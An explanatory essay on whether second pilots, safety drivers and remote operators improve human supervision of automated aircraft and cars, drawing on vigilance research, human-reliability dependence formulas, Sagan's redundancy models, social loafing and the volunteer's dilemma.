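# Do two-person crews and backup operators prevent failures in supervising automation?

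## What do supervisors of automation do, and what is the second person for?

Supervising automation means watching a machine perform a task in order to notice its failures and take over. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, and drivers do it whenever a car steers and brakes for them. People tend to supervise poorly when the machine works well, so airlines and developers of self-driving cars have often added a second person to watch. This is called human redundancy, in which two or more people share a task that one could do alone, so that if one fails, another can compensate.

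When an airliner is in cruise, the autopilot holds the height and follows the route, and the pilots might not touch the controls for hours. They still divide the work. The "pilot flying" controls the flight path through the autopilot, and the "pilot monitoring" checks it. *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines, recommends that one pilot hold each role at all times and that they swap roles aloud, with one assigning the role and the other accepting it. The pilot flying should hand over control before starting anything that would distract from managing the flight path.

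The monitoring pilot must follow the aircraft's path and energy (roughly, its speed and height) and anticipate how both will shortly change. Both pilots must keep track of the autopilot's mode, for instance whether it is holding a height or climbing at a set rate, because modes can change without a pilot's command. A strip on the display shows the current mode. The monitoring pilot should also compare the aircraft's behaviour with what its pitch and power settings normally produce, and remember that the displays may be wrong.

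Then somebody has to act. In an FAA example, the monitoring pilot calls out that the aircraft is slightly above its proper descent path, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two calls in a row and safety requires it, the monitoring pilot announces that they have control and breaks off the landing.

A driver who supervises an automated car has much the same duties, but far less time and usually nobody to call out to. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reproduced a hard case in a driving simulator. The automated car followed a path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle, and the driver had to notice and intervene. The failure was silent, as if the car had not perceived the motorcycle at all, so a driver who waited for a dashboard warning would react too late.

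### Why people stop watching

That driver would make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not announce it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the automation although other information contradicts it, as when a pilot obeys a faulty steering cue while the altimeter shows that the aircraft is too low. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat both as results of over-relying on an automated system. When one person makes a commission error, a second monitor can see the action and challenge it, but after an omission error the second monitor has to find the problem from scratch.

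Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically because it has rarely failed. Expertise does not prevent it. Kahn and colleagues recount that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. A failure can make people check more carefully, but apparently not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own), participants caught a hidden defect more often when it came right after a visible failure. This advantage shrank when a correct result came in between.

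People also get worse at watching over time, whether or not they have a machine to trust. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His laboratory subjects watched for brief, occasional signals, and after the first half hour they reliably detected fewer of them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

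Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when psychologists started to separate sensitivity, which is how well a watcher can tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting one. A tired watcher might lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report, and early experiments supported both explanations. The watcher might also have looked away, nodded off or started to daydream. This is hard to rule out, because a spell with no responses looks in the data like a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to report.

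The rarity of failures makes all this harder. When searching single images, people who miss about 10 per cent of common targets can miss 30 to 40 per cent of the same targets when these are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there. People needed more evidence to report a target, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether one was present, hardly changed. The average shift is probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, but its direction is highly consistent.

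People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even highly dangerous ones. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which licensed drivers watched road clips a third of a second long and judged whether each showed a hazard that called for immediate action. When drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when 4 per cent of clips showed a hazard as when 50 per cent did. Without that feedback, the effect was smaller. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across their studies and suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback just confirms that there was nothing to find.

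A supervisor may likewise learn to expect nothing to go wrong on an uneventful flight or drive. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments supervised an automated vehicle, and few of the pooled studies went below one target in a hundred looks. Good automation fails far less often than that. Real supervisors seem more likely to do worse than the laboratory figures than to do better. A second person on the same trip has the same reasons to expect nothing to go wrong.

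### Four jobs for a second person

The FAA says that pilots are often unaware that their own monitoring has slipped. The basic case for a second monitor, meaning any additional person whose duty is to notice what the first supervisor misses, is that people cannot easily correct a lapse they are unaware of. Noticing is one of four jobs that a second person may have.

To catch a failure, a person must be watching the machine when it fails and know enough to see that something is wrong. That person must also be willing to speak up, which is why the FAA wants airlines to specify what the monitoring pilot should say, when, and how assertively.

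Replacing an incapacitated colleague takes less watching and more skill. The replacement must first notice that the colleague is no longer doing the task, then be able to do all of it. A pilot can be unable to function while sitting upright with a hand near the controls. The rule about two unanswered calls is partly a test for this "subtle incapacitation".

A second person may also take over part of the workload. One pilot talks to air traffic control, reads the checklist or makes entries in the flight computer while the other keeps attending to the flight path. At some airlines, when the pilot flying steers by hand, the monitoring pilot enters all the flight guidance settings.

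The second person's remaining job is to keep the first attentive. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance among Mackworth's watchers. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. Urging Mackworth's watchers to be especially attentive had no effect, and explaining the problem does not seem to help either. In one experiment that Song and Wolfe reanalysed, telling half the drivers about the rarity effect beforehand made no difference. So a colleague who takes a turn at the watch probably helps more than one who says "stay alert". It is less clear whether conversation works like Mackworth's telephone call, because it can distract as well as rouse.

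Pilots' account of what they would lose by flying alone closely matches these jobs. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, lists workload, threats that grow into errors, incapacitation and fatigue among the dangers of leaving one pilot at the controls. The federation has an obvious interest in two-pilot cockpits, but it took the list from the European regulator's assessment.

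An arrangement can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. This divided the work sensibly enough, with one pilot talking while the other flew. But new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes tended to arrive at the same point, and the announcement kept one pilot from listening when both needed to hear them. The airline dropped the requirement.

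One proposal is to let one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone. The resting pilot can still replace a colleague who falls ill, if something raises the alarm and there is time to wake up and assess the situation. Until then, the resting pilot notices nothing, shares none of the workload and does nothing to keep the other pilot awake.

### The main arrangements

The airline pair is the most complete of the arrangements in use. Both people can fly the aircraft, both have full controls, and the monitoring pilot has a defined duty to watch. The industry used to call this person the "pilot not flying". An FAA committee notes that the agency's guidance began to stress "pilot monitoring" in 2003 so that the title would describe what the person does.

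Test cars have often carried a driver plus a second operator who records data. The driver watches the road and takes over when the automation errs, while the operator types notes on what the system did. The second person is there mainly to divide the workload. This helps keep the driver's eyes off the laptop, but the operator looks at it for much of the trip and so spots problems on the road only incidentally. Uber had stopped using a second operator some months before one of its test cars, with a single operator aboard, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

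A backup operator does not normally drive or fly but must step in when the automation fails. One kind is a safety monitor without full controls, who rides in an automated vehicle and can perhaps press a stop button but has no wheel or pedals within reach. The monitor can notice as much as a driver could but can at most stop the vehicle, which is not always the safe response.

Remote supervisors watch through cameras, and many attend only to vehicles that need help, so they may never see a given failure. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven US companies, describes remote assistance operators as people who intervene when an automated vehicle meets an uncertain or dangerous situation, with duties that vary by company. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff step in. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide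 for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, too many for anyone to watch continuously. If the supervisor relies on the car to call for help, they cannot help with a silent failure, because a car that has not detected a motorcycle will not request help with it.

Most remote staff only advise the driving software, but Tesla's can also drive the car. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin asked for help in July 2025, and a remote operator took over from the monitor, sped up, and drove the car over the kerb into a metal fence.

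In the last arrangement, the second person checks the work after the first has finished, as when a second radiologist rereads a scan or an inspector signs off a mechanic's repair. This suits work that leaves something to inspect and can wait for the inspection, so it doesn't help when a car swerves. Pilots use a quick version in the cockpit. One pilot selects a new autopilot mode, and both then verify on the display that the aircraft has accepted it. People can easily start doing such checks by rote. The FAA advises pilots to answer a checklist item with the actual setting or value, because a reply of "set" or "checked" gives less chance to confirm that the action was right.

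### What counts as preventing a failure

A second person prevents failures if two people have fewer harmful outcomes than one person would have had with the same machine and task. The most natural ways of counting leave out a necessary part of that comparison.

Counting the second person's catches can overstate how much that person helps. Suppose a machine fails 100 times and a person working alone misses 10 of the failures. With a colleague present, the same person watches a little less closely and misses 16, of which the colleague catches 8. The colleague has made 8 catches, but the pair still misses 8 failures, only 2 fewer than the person working alone. Psychologists' work on social loafing (making less effort in a group) and diffusion of responsibility (feeling less responsible when others share a duty) gives reason to expect some decline in attention like this.

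Counting accidents, by contrast, makes second people look less useful than they are. A crash with two people aboard leads to an investigation, but a remark that prevented a crash seldom leaves a record, so a list of crews who failed together cannot by itself show that second people are useless. A fair comparison also counts the harm that second people cause, including the fence in Austin. It keeps the machine and the task the same, because a lone pilot in a light aircraft differs from an airline crew in equipment, training and weather as well as in number.

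The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) came close to this standard when it studied whether cruise flight with one pilot at the controls would be at least as safe as current multi-crew operations. It concluded that, with today's cockpits, equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the absence of cross-checking among the risks for which the study found no adequate remedy. The finding puts the burden of proof on those who would remove the second pilot, but it doesn't measure how many accidents that pilot prevents.

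## How much safety should a second monitor add in theory?

Suppose a car has two brake circuits, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third such circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* takes this illustration from Jonathan Bendor, who wrote about redundancy in government.

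The simplest estimate of what a second monitor adds assumes that the two people's misses are unrelated. If each misses a failure with probability p, both miss it with probability p². Two people who each miss 10 per cent of failures would then let only 1 per cent through together.

Two people's joint error rate will rarely be as low as the square of one person's rate. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called such a rate "most unusual" when one worker checks another's task. They also showed how much assuming independent errors can understate the risk, using an operator who has to reopen two neighbouring valves, either of which is enough to keep the system working. If the operator forgets each valve once in 100 times and the two lapses are unrelated, both valves stay shut once in 10,000 times. But an operator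 who forgets one valve may be certain to forget the other, in which case both stay shut once in 100 times.

Squaring one person's miss rate to estimate the rate for two assumes that each person watches as well with a partner as alone, and that their misses are unrelated. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

### If both people watch less closely

Let p be the probability that a person watching alone misses a failure, and let q be the probability that each member of a pair misses it. People may watch less carefully when somebody else is watching too, so q may be higher than p. If the two people's misses are still independent, both miss the failure with probability q². The pair then misses fewer failures than one person on average, as long as q is below the square root of p.

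Two people can each miss more failures together than they would alone and still do better as a pair than one person. The limit is the square root of the rate at which one person misses failures alone. If that rate is 10 per cent, the limit is about 32 per cent, so each person could miss three times as many when paired and the pair would still do slightly better than one. For people who miss only 1 per cent alone, the limit is 10 per cent, or ten times as many. The margin is smaller for people who miss more failures alone. If a lone person misses half, the limit is about 71 per cent.

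So reduced effort can remove much of the benefit without making the pair worse than one person. If q doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the pair misses 4 per cent of failures. That is four times the 1 per cent from the simple calculation, but less than half of the 10 per cent that one person working alone would miss.

### If one miss makes the other more likely

Dependence is the degree to which one person's miss makes the other person's miss more likely. Let q be the probability that the first person in a pair misses a failure, and c the probability that the second person also misses it when the first has. The pair misses the failure with probability q × c. Two people do better than one person working alone, who misses it with probability p, when q × c is below p.

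Two things can raise c above q. One person may influence the other directly, for instance by remarking that everything looks normal, or a common cause, such as fatigue or a misleading display, may affect both. Swain and Guttmann drew this distinction but made little use of it, because they thought almost all dependence in human work came from common causes.

A common cause can greatly reduce the benefit of a second monitor even if the two people never speak. Suppose that 90 of every 100 failures are easy to see, and each person misses 5 per cent of them. The other 10 are obscure, and each person misses 55 per cent of those. Each person then misses 10 failures in 100 overall. Within each group the two people's misses are unrelated, yet the pair misses about 3.3 failures in 100, not the 1 expected if their misses were unrelated overall, because both tend to miss the obscure ones. A colleague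 who found different things obscure would help more. *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, a talk on dependable engineering, makes the same general point, that asking others to check our work is valuable because their outlook differs from ours.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook divides dependence into five levels, from zero to complete, each with a formula for c. In Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the five become one expression:

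c = a + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the degree of dependence. One interpretation is that the second person always repeats the first person's miss in a fraction a of cases, and has the usual chance, q, of missing the failure in the rest. In the handbook, a can be 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1.

The table applies these values to a person who misses 10 per cent of failures when alone. In one column, each member of the pair slackens and misses 20 per cent. In the last column, neither slackens.

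| Dependence | Formula for c | c if q = 0.20 | Pair's miss rate if q = 0.20 | Pair's miss rate if q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | q | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19q)/20 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q)/7 | 0.31 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + q)/2 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The pair that slackens still does better than the lone person's 0.10 at moderate dependence, and does worse only at high dependence. The two are equal at a = 0.375, where c is one half.

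A pair can miss more failures than one person would only if its members watch less carefully than they would alone. If they stay as careful, the worst case is complete dependence, in which the second monitor misses every failure the first one misses and so adds nothing. If they become less careful, the degree of dependence determines how much of the loss the second person makes up for.

Dependence also limits how much a second monitor can help, even when both people are careful. At moderate dependence, the chance that the second monitor misses a failure the first has missed (c) can't fall below 1/7. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts misses at most sevenfold, provided the first keeps watching as well as before. At high dependence, it can at most halve them. Two people who each miss one failure in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but at high dependence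 they miss about one in 200.

### How far to trust the formulas

The handbook's numbers look more precise than they are. Swain and Guttmann first decided what seemed psychologically sound and then chose convenient mathematics to fit it. They wrote that much of the handbook rested on their own judgement, and they hoped others would check it. They put no level between high and complete dependence because they expected it to make little difference to the result. Where data existed, they wanted analysts to use it instead of the handbook's numbers, by watching the two tasks many times and counting how often the second fails after the first has failed.

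Few people seem to have done this counting. Yang and Park report that the values of a had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model for assessing how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. According to Yang and Park, alternatives to the old equations have largely remained at the research stage.

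Their own first estimates come from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. These figures are weak evidence because each rests on just one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. They also concern successive actions by the same operator, who is presumably more likely to carry a misunderstanding from one step to the next than a colleague is to pick it up.

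Another formula gives some idea of how much the choice of formula matters. Before writing the handbook, Swain and Guttmann had estimated the joint miss rate at moderate dependence by multiplying the rates at zero and complete dependence and taking the square root (the geometric mean). For high dependence, they did the same with the moderate and complete rates. In the worked example, this gives about 0.089 at moderate dependence and 0.134 at high dependence, so the pair still does better at the moderate level and worse at the high one. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Swain and Guttmann devised both formulas.

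Choosing a level for a cockpit or a test car is again a matter of judgement. The handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence when actions are close together in time and space and when the people are similar in status, training and responsibility, and to choose the higher level if in doubt between two. Two airline pilots sit side by side, look at similar displays and have similar training, which are reasons not to assume zero or low dependence, although their separate duties are a reason to assume less. A second operator in a test car who looks mostly at a laptop may be less dependent on the driver, but is also likely to have a much higher miss rate.

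For the pair in the table, at least, the comparison with one person doesn't require the formulas. The pair does better than one person if the second member catches more than half of what the first misses, whatever the reason for the misses. An experiment can directly measure the share that the second member catches.

### When extra people reduce safety

Scott Sagan took the argument beyond dependence in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Experts were urging the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that more guards could produce less security. Long extracts from the paper in Farnam Street describe three ways redundancy backfires.

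An added component can destroy the others. Sagan gave the example of an extra aircraft engine, which may keep the aircraft flying if the rest fail but may also explode or start a fire. He supposed that 40 per cent of engine failures disable every other engine. Under this assumption, if engines rarely fail and the aircraft can fly on one, two engines are about a fifth safer than one, but three are about a fifth more dangerous than one. Sagan reported that Boeing used a similar analysis in choosing two engines for its 777.

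A second monitor may also cause harm, by distracting the first or by taking control wrongly, as Tesla's remote operator did in Austin. This matters because good automation seldom fails, which leaves the second monitor few accidents to prevent. Suppose the automation fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000. A lone supervisor who misses 10 per cent of failures lets through one per 100,000 trips, and a pair that misses 4 per cent lets through 0.4. The second person therefore prevents 0.6 accidents per 100,000 trips, or about one per 170,000. If that person causes accidents more often than that, the pair is worse than one supervisor, even though it catches more failures.

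People can also take more risk because they have a backup. Sagan interpreted the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber ring sealing a joint in the booster rocket, but managers were reassured by a second ring behind it, which the cold also impaired. In automated driving, a company might reason that having two people on board makes it safe to test less reliable software. If one person would let through 10 per cent of failures and a pair would let through 4 per cent, software that fails two and a half times as often would cancel the gain.

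Sagan's remaining mechanism is social loafing, which he calls "social shirking". Unlike brake circuits, people may make less effort when they know they have a backup. In his numerical model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard otherwise succeeds or fails independently, the force's effectiveness is as follows.

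| Guards | Effectiveness of each | Effectiveness of the force |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Two or three people therefore still do better than one. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey make this point in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, even though people in their own experiment checked less in pairs. Four guards are barely better than one, and five or more are clearly worse. Two guards satisfy the square-root condition because each one's failure rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40, which is below the limit of 0.50. Adding dependence can reverse the result. At the handbook's high level of dependence, both guards fail together 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one guard alone.

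The collapse at six guards depends heavily on how effort declines. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changed the model so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The force then reaches about 92 per cent effectiveness and declines slowly. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5 per cent, the force soon approaches 100 per cent. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is the limit.

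He also saw reasons why guards might become more effective as their numbers rise. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. A supervisor of automation has no attackers to fear, but a second person could still make the first more effective. If a colleague keeps the first person alert, q is lower than p, and the pair notices more than one person would alone, at any level of dependence.

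Bunn noted that there was no public data on the strength of these effects, so Sagan's model shows what could happen, not what usually does. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a simulation of a guard force that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode failures could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can't establish how often real guards behave this way.

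Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) concluded in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that backups in technical systems rarely fail independently but generally still reduce the chance of failure. That seems the right starting expectation for a second person too, but with less confidence, because people, unlike machine parts, can slacken when someone else shares the task.

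### From noticing to preventing

All these miss rates count a failure as dealt with once somebody notices it. But a second monitor must also speak or act, and be believed if somebody else holds the controls, all in time to deal with the failure.

The chance of completing the chain, r, is the product of each link's chance of success given that the earlier links have held. It is the share of the first person's misses that the second person rescues. If p and q now cover everything the first person fails to handle in time, whether unnoticed or noticed too late, the pair's probability of harm is q × (1 − r). The pair is safer than one person when r is greater than 1 − p/q.

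With p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the pair does better than one person only if the second person rescues more than half of the first person's misses. At zero dependence, the second person notices 80 per cent of them. Suppose they then speak up 90 per cent of the time, the driver or pilot believes them 90 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the resulting corrections come soon enough. The second person then rescues about 58 per cent of the misses, and the pair fails on 8.3 per cent of occasions, about twice the 4 per cent in the table. At moderate dependence, the same three steps reduce the rescues to half of the misses, and the pair is no better than one person, even though none of the steps looks especially weak.

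A monitor's weakest step limits how much safety the monitor can add. Suppose a driver misses problems 10 per cent of the time alone but 20 per cent of the time when paired with a monitor. The monitor notices 80 per cent of the driver's misses and always speaks up and convinces the driver, but is in time on only 30 per cent of occasions. The pair then fails 15.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than the driver alone. Training the monitor to notice every miss would reduce this only to 14 per cent. If the monitor still noticed 80 per cent but was in time on 90 per cent of occasions, the pair would fail 5.6 per cent of the time.

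A second monitor may fail to speak up for social reasons. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed two-person checks in hazardous industries and found little evidence on how well they work. One problem they encountered at a nuclear site was that people checking the work of someone senior may not raise their concerns, out of deference. A vague report can be as bad as silence. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to confirm independently what helicopters they were looking at. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and said only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

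The time available to correct an error depends mostly on the task. Watson and Sides note that finding an error after it has happened helps only if there is still a chance to correct it before it does damage. Bunn similarly noted that even excellent guards may arrive too late unless something delays the attackers. A pilot who notices a slow loss of speed in cruise may have time to mention it and explain, even if the other pilot doesn't believe it at first. On an approach, the FAA's rule lets the monitoring pilot take over after two unanswered calls without having to persuade the other pilot, but making the calls takes some of the available time. If a car is swerving towards a motorcycle, someone sitting beside the driver may have time for only one word. Unless that person has a brake pedal or a stop button, the driver still has to hear the word, understand it and react.

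## Why might two people each watch less carefully than one?

Psychologists have studied two reasons why people might watch less carefully in a pair than alone. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act because others share the duty. The other is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they work with others. Economists add that relying on a colleague can be reasonable for each person even when it is bad for the pair. Hardly any of the classic evidence comes from people watching machines, so it is a better guide to how these mechanisms work than to how strong they are in a cockpit or a car.

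### Leaving it to somebody else

In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), New York University students sat in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. Each student believed that one, two or five others were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One voice began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent, as if the speaker were having a seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters measured how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

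| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time | Chance that at least one bystander reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, which assumes the bystanders act independently. Each student was less likely to report when others were listening, yet by the end of the seizure the victim's chance of getting help was almost the same in all three cases. A lone student failed to report 15 per cent of the time. With two bystanders, each failed 38 per cent of the time, just under the 39 per cent above which the pair would have done worse than a lone student.

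But larger groups were slower to help. Within 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while a group of five would never have helped. The evidence is weaker for pairs, because the difference in speed between one bystander and two was not statistically significant.

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that those who can't see the others may assume somebody is already helping. The students who didn't help were not indifferent, as many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said this had not affected what they did. A crew member who sincerely denies relying on a colleague may be wrong in the same way.

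All of these students heard the seizure, so the experiment tested whether people act on a problem they have noticed. Supervisors of automation also have to make the effort to notice problems.

### Working less hard in company

A group can produce less than the total its members could produce alone because they interfere with one another. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated this loss from the loss that occurs when members try less hard. They asked 36 male students, in groups of six, to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they could not tell who else was shouting. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed that one or five others were shouting with him.

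When two students actually shouted together, they produced 66 per cent of the combined sound pressure of their solo efforts. A student who only believed he had one partner produced 82 per cent of his solo level, a drop that poor coordination cannot explain. With five imagined partners, he produced 74 per cent. Most of the drop came with the first partner, so people evidently loaf even in pairs. Latané and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier rope-pulling experiment. Blindfolded people pulled 90 per cent as hard as they did alone when they believed one other person was pulling, and 85 per cent as hard when they believed there were more.

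One of their explanations is that nobody can give a group member precise credit or blame. Another is that people aim for a result that seems good enough, which is easier to reach with help. Either could apply to two people watching an autopilot, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over. Every shout adds to the group's total, whereas only one person needs to catch a failure, so an 18 per cent drop in effort could mean many more missed failures or hardly any more. In a 1977 study they cite, which is somewhat closer to supervision, people who evaluated poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among several anonymous evaluators than when they alone were responsible.

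Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, pooled 78 studies and found that people tend to work less hard in a group than alone, across many tasks and kinds of people. They proposed that people work harder in a group the more they expect their own effort to affect an outcome they value. Effort falls when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task means little, or when colleagues will do well enough anyway. A second monitor's job has at least two of these features, because the first person would usually notice the problem anyway and a colleague can't easily tell attentive watching from staring ahead.

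### When relying on a colleague is rational

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that can produce the same result without laziness or confusion. Suppose two people both see a problem and either can fix it. Fixing it is worth b to each of them, but the person who acts loses k in effort or embarrassment, where k is less than b. If nobody acts, both get nothing. One person alone always acts, because b − k is better than nothing. With two people, each would rather leave it to the other and get b without losing k.

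If they are in the same position and can't agree who will act, the game has one equilibrium that treats them alike, in which each acts at random. Let x be the probability that each abstains. Acting brings b − k for certain. Abstaining brings b if the other person acts, so it is worth b(1 − x) on average. Neither has a reason to change when the two are equal, which gives

x = k/b

The probability that neither person acts is (k/b)², where k is the effort of acting and b is the benefit of fixing the problem. If the effort is half the benefit, each person chooses not to act half the time, so a quarter of the problems go unfixed, whereas one person alone would fix them all.

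Each of the two people still gets b − k on average, the same as they would alone, because the effort they save makes up for the extra failures they suffer. Passengers and pedestrians save no effort, so the extra failures leave them worse off.

People volunteer somewhat more often than they would in equilibrium. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) reports a test at the University of Mannheim in which 39 per cent abstained when paired with an equal, compared with a predicted 50 per cent. At that rate, both members of a pair would abstain about 15 per cent of the time, rather than 25. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) confirmed in the laboratory that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups.

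Group size mattered less in a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) paid people to rate internet comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer to rate another batch. If anyone in a team volunteered, every member received a 0.90 euro bonus. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers whose bonus depended only on their own decision volunteered more often, so sharing the task still reduced willingness to volunteer.

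The workers in the main experiment knew that their ratings had a use. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told another set of workers that the extra task served no purpose beyond the payment, group size did have an effect. In the main experiment, workers who expected a colleague to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of free riding. Perhaps they didn't want to seem selfish. Professional crews presumably care about their work and their reputations at least as much, although this experiment had no teams of two.

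The volunteer's dilemma applies when somebody has seen a problem and must decide whether to act. Watching comes earlier, and people can do it more or less carefully. In the free-rider model in *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005), each team member chooses how likely they are to miss an error. Missing fewer errors takes more effort, and if everybody misses an error, each member receives the full punishment. In this model, adding a member always makes the others watch less carefully, because the newcomer would catch some of the errors that their extra effort would have caught.

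Whether a pair misses more errors than one person depends on how the effort needed to halve a person's miss rate changes with each halving. Cheng states this condition in terms of elasticity. If every halving takes the same additional effort, two people miss exactly as many errors as one. Someone who misses 10 per cent alone would miss 32 per cent in a pair, and the two together would still miss 10 per cent. If each halving takes more effort than the last, the pair does better than one person. For example, if total effort grows with the square of the number of halvings, each member of the pair misses about 25 per cent and together they miss about 6 per cent. If each halving takes less effort than the last, the pair does worse.

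Rising effort seems the more plausible assumption for supervising a car. Looking up from a phone prevents many misses with little effort, while cutting a few misses to almost none may take unbroken concentration. Cheng offers no data on this, so the model leaves the question open. In the volunteer's dilemma, two people do worse than one however much effort watching takes, but only because a person alone never fails in that model.

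### Roles and rank

Both models treat the two people as interchangeable, but airline pilots are not. The volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the other never does. Two strangers can't easily settle which of them will act, but a crew can by assigning roles. The FAA's rule about two unanswered calls specifies when the duty to act passes from one pilot to the other. Pilots can also talk to each other and hear whether the other has spoken, and they expect an instructor or employer to judge their individual work.

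A pilot who has noticed that the aircraft is about to hit a hill has far more to gain than to lose by speaking. If k is one hundredth of b, two people both stay silent once in 10,000 times. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes that, in general, somebody is more likely to act when failure would do more damage. This is less reassuring for watching, because the gain from another minute's attention is b multiplied by the small chance that something goes wrong in that minute and the colleague misses it. A remote supervisor has still less to gain, because they don't share the physical danger.

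The models also assume that people choose how carefully to watch. Many lapses of attention aren't choices, because people are often unaware of them. Assigning roles and raising the stakes can therefore prevent only some lapses.

Rank can also settle who acts, because a junior person may defer to a senior colleague's judgement instead of using their own. The junior person may watch less because they assume the senior one is watching, or may notice a problem and keep quiet, as Watson and Sides found at a nuclear site. Only watching less makes the junior person miss more problems, but both behaviours reduce what the pair can catch.

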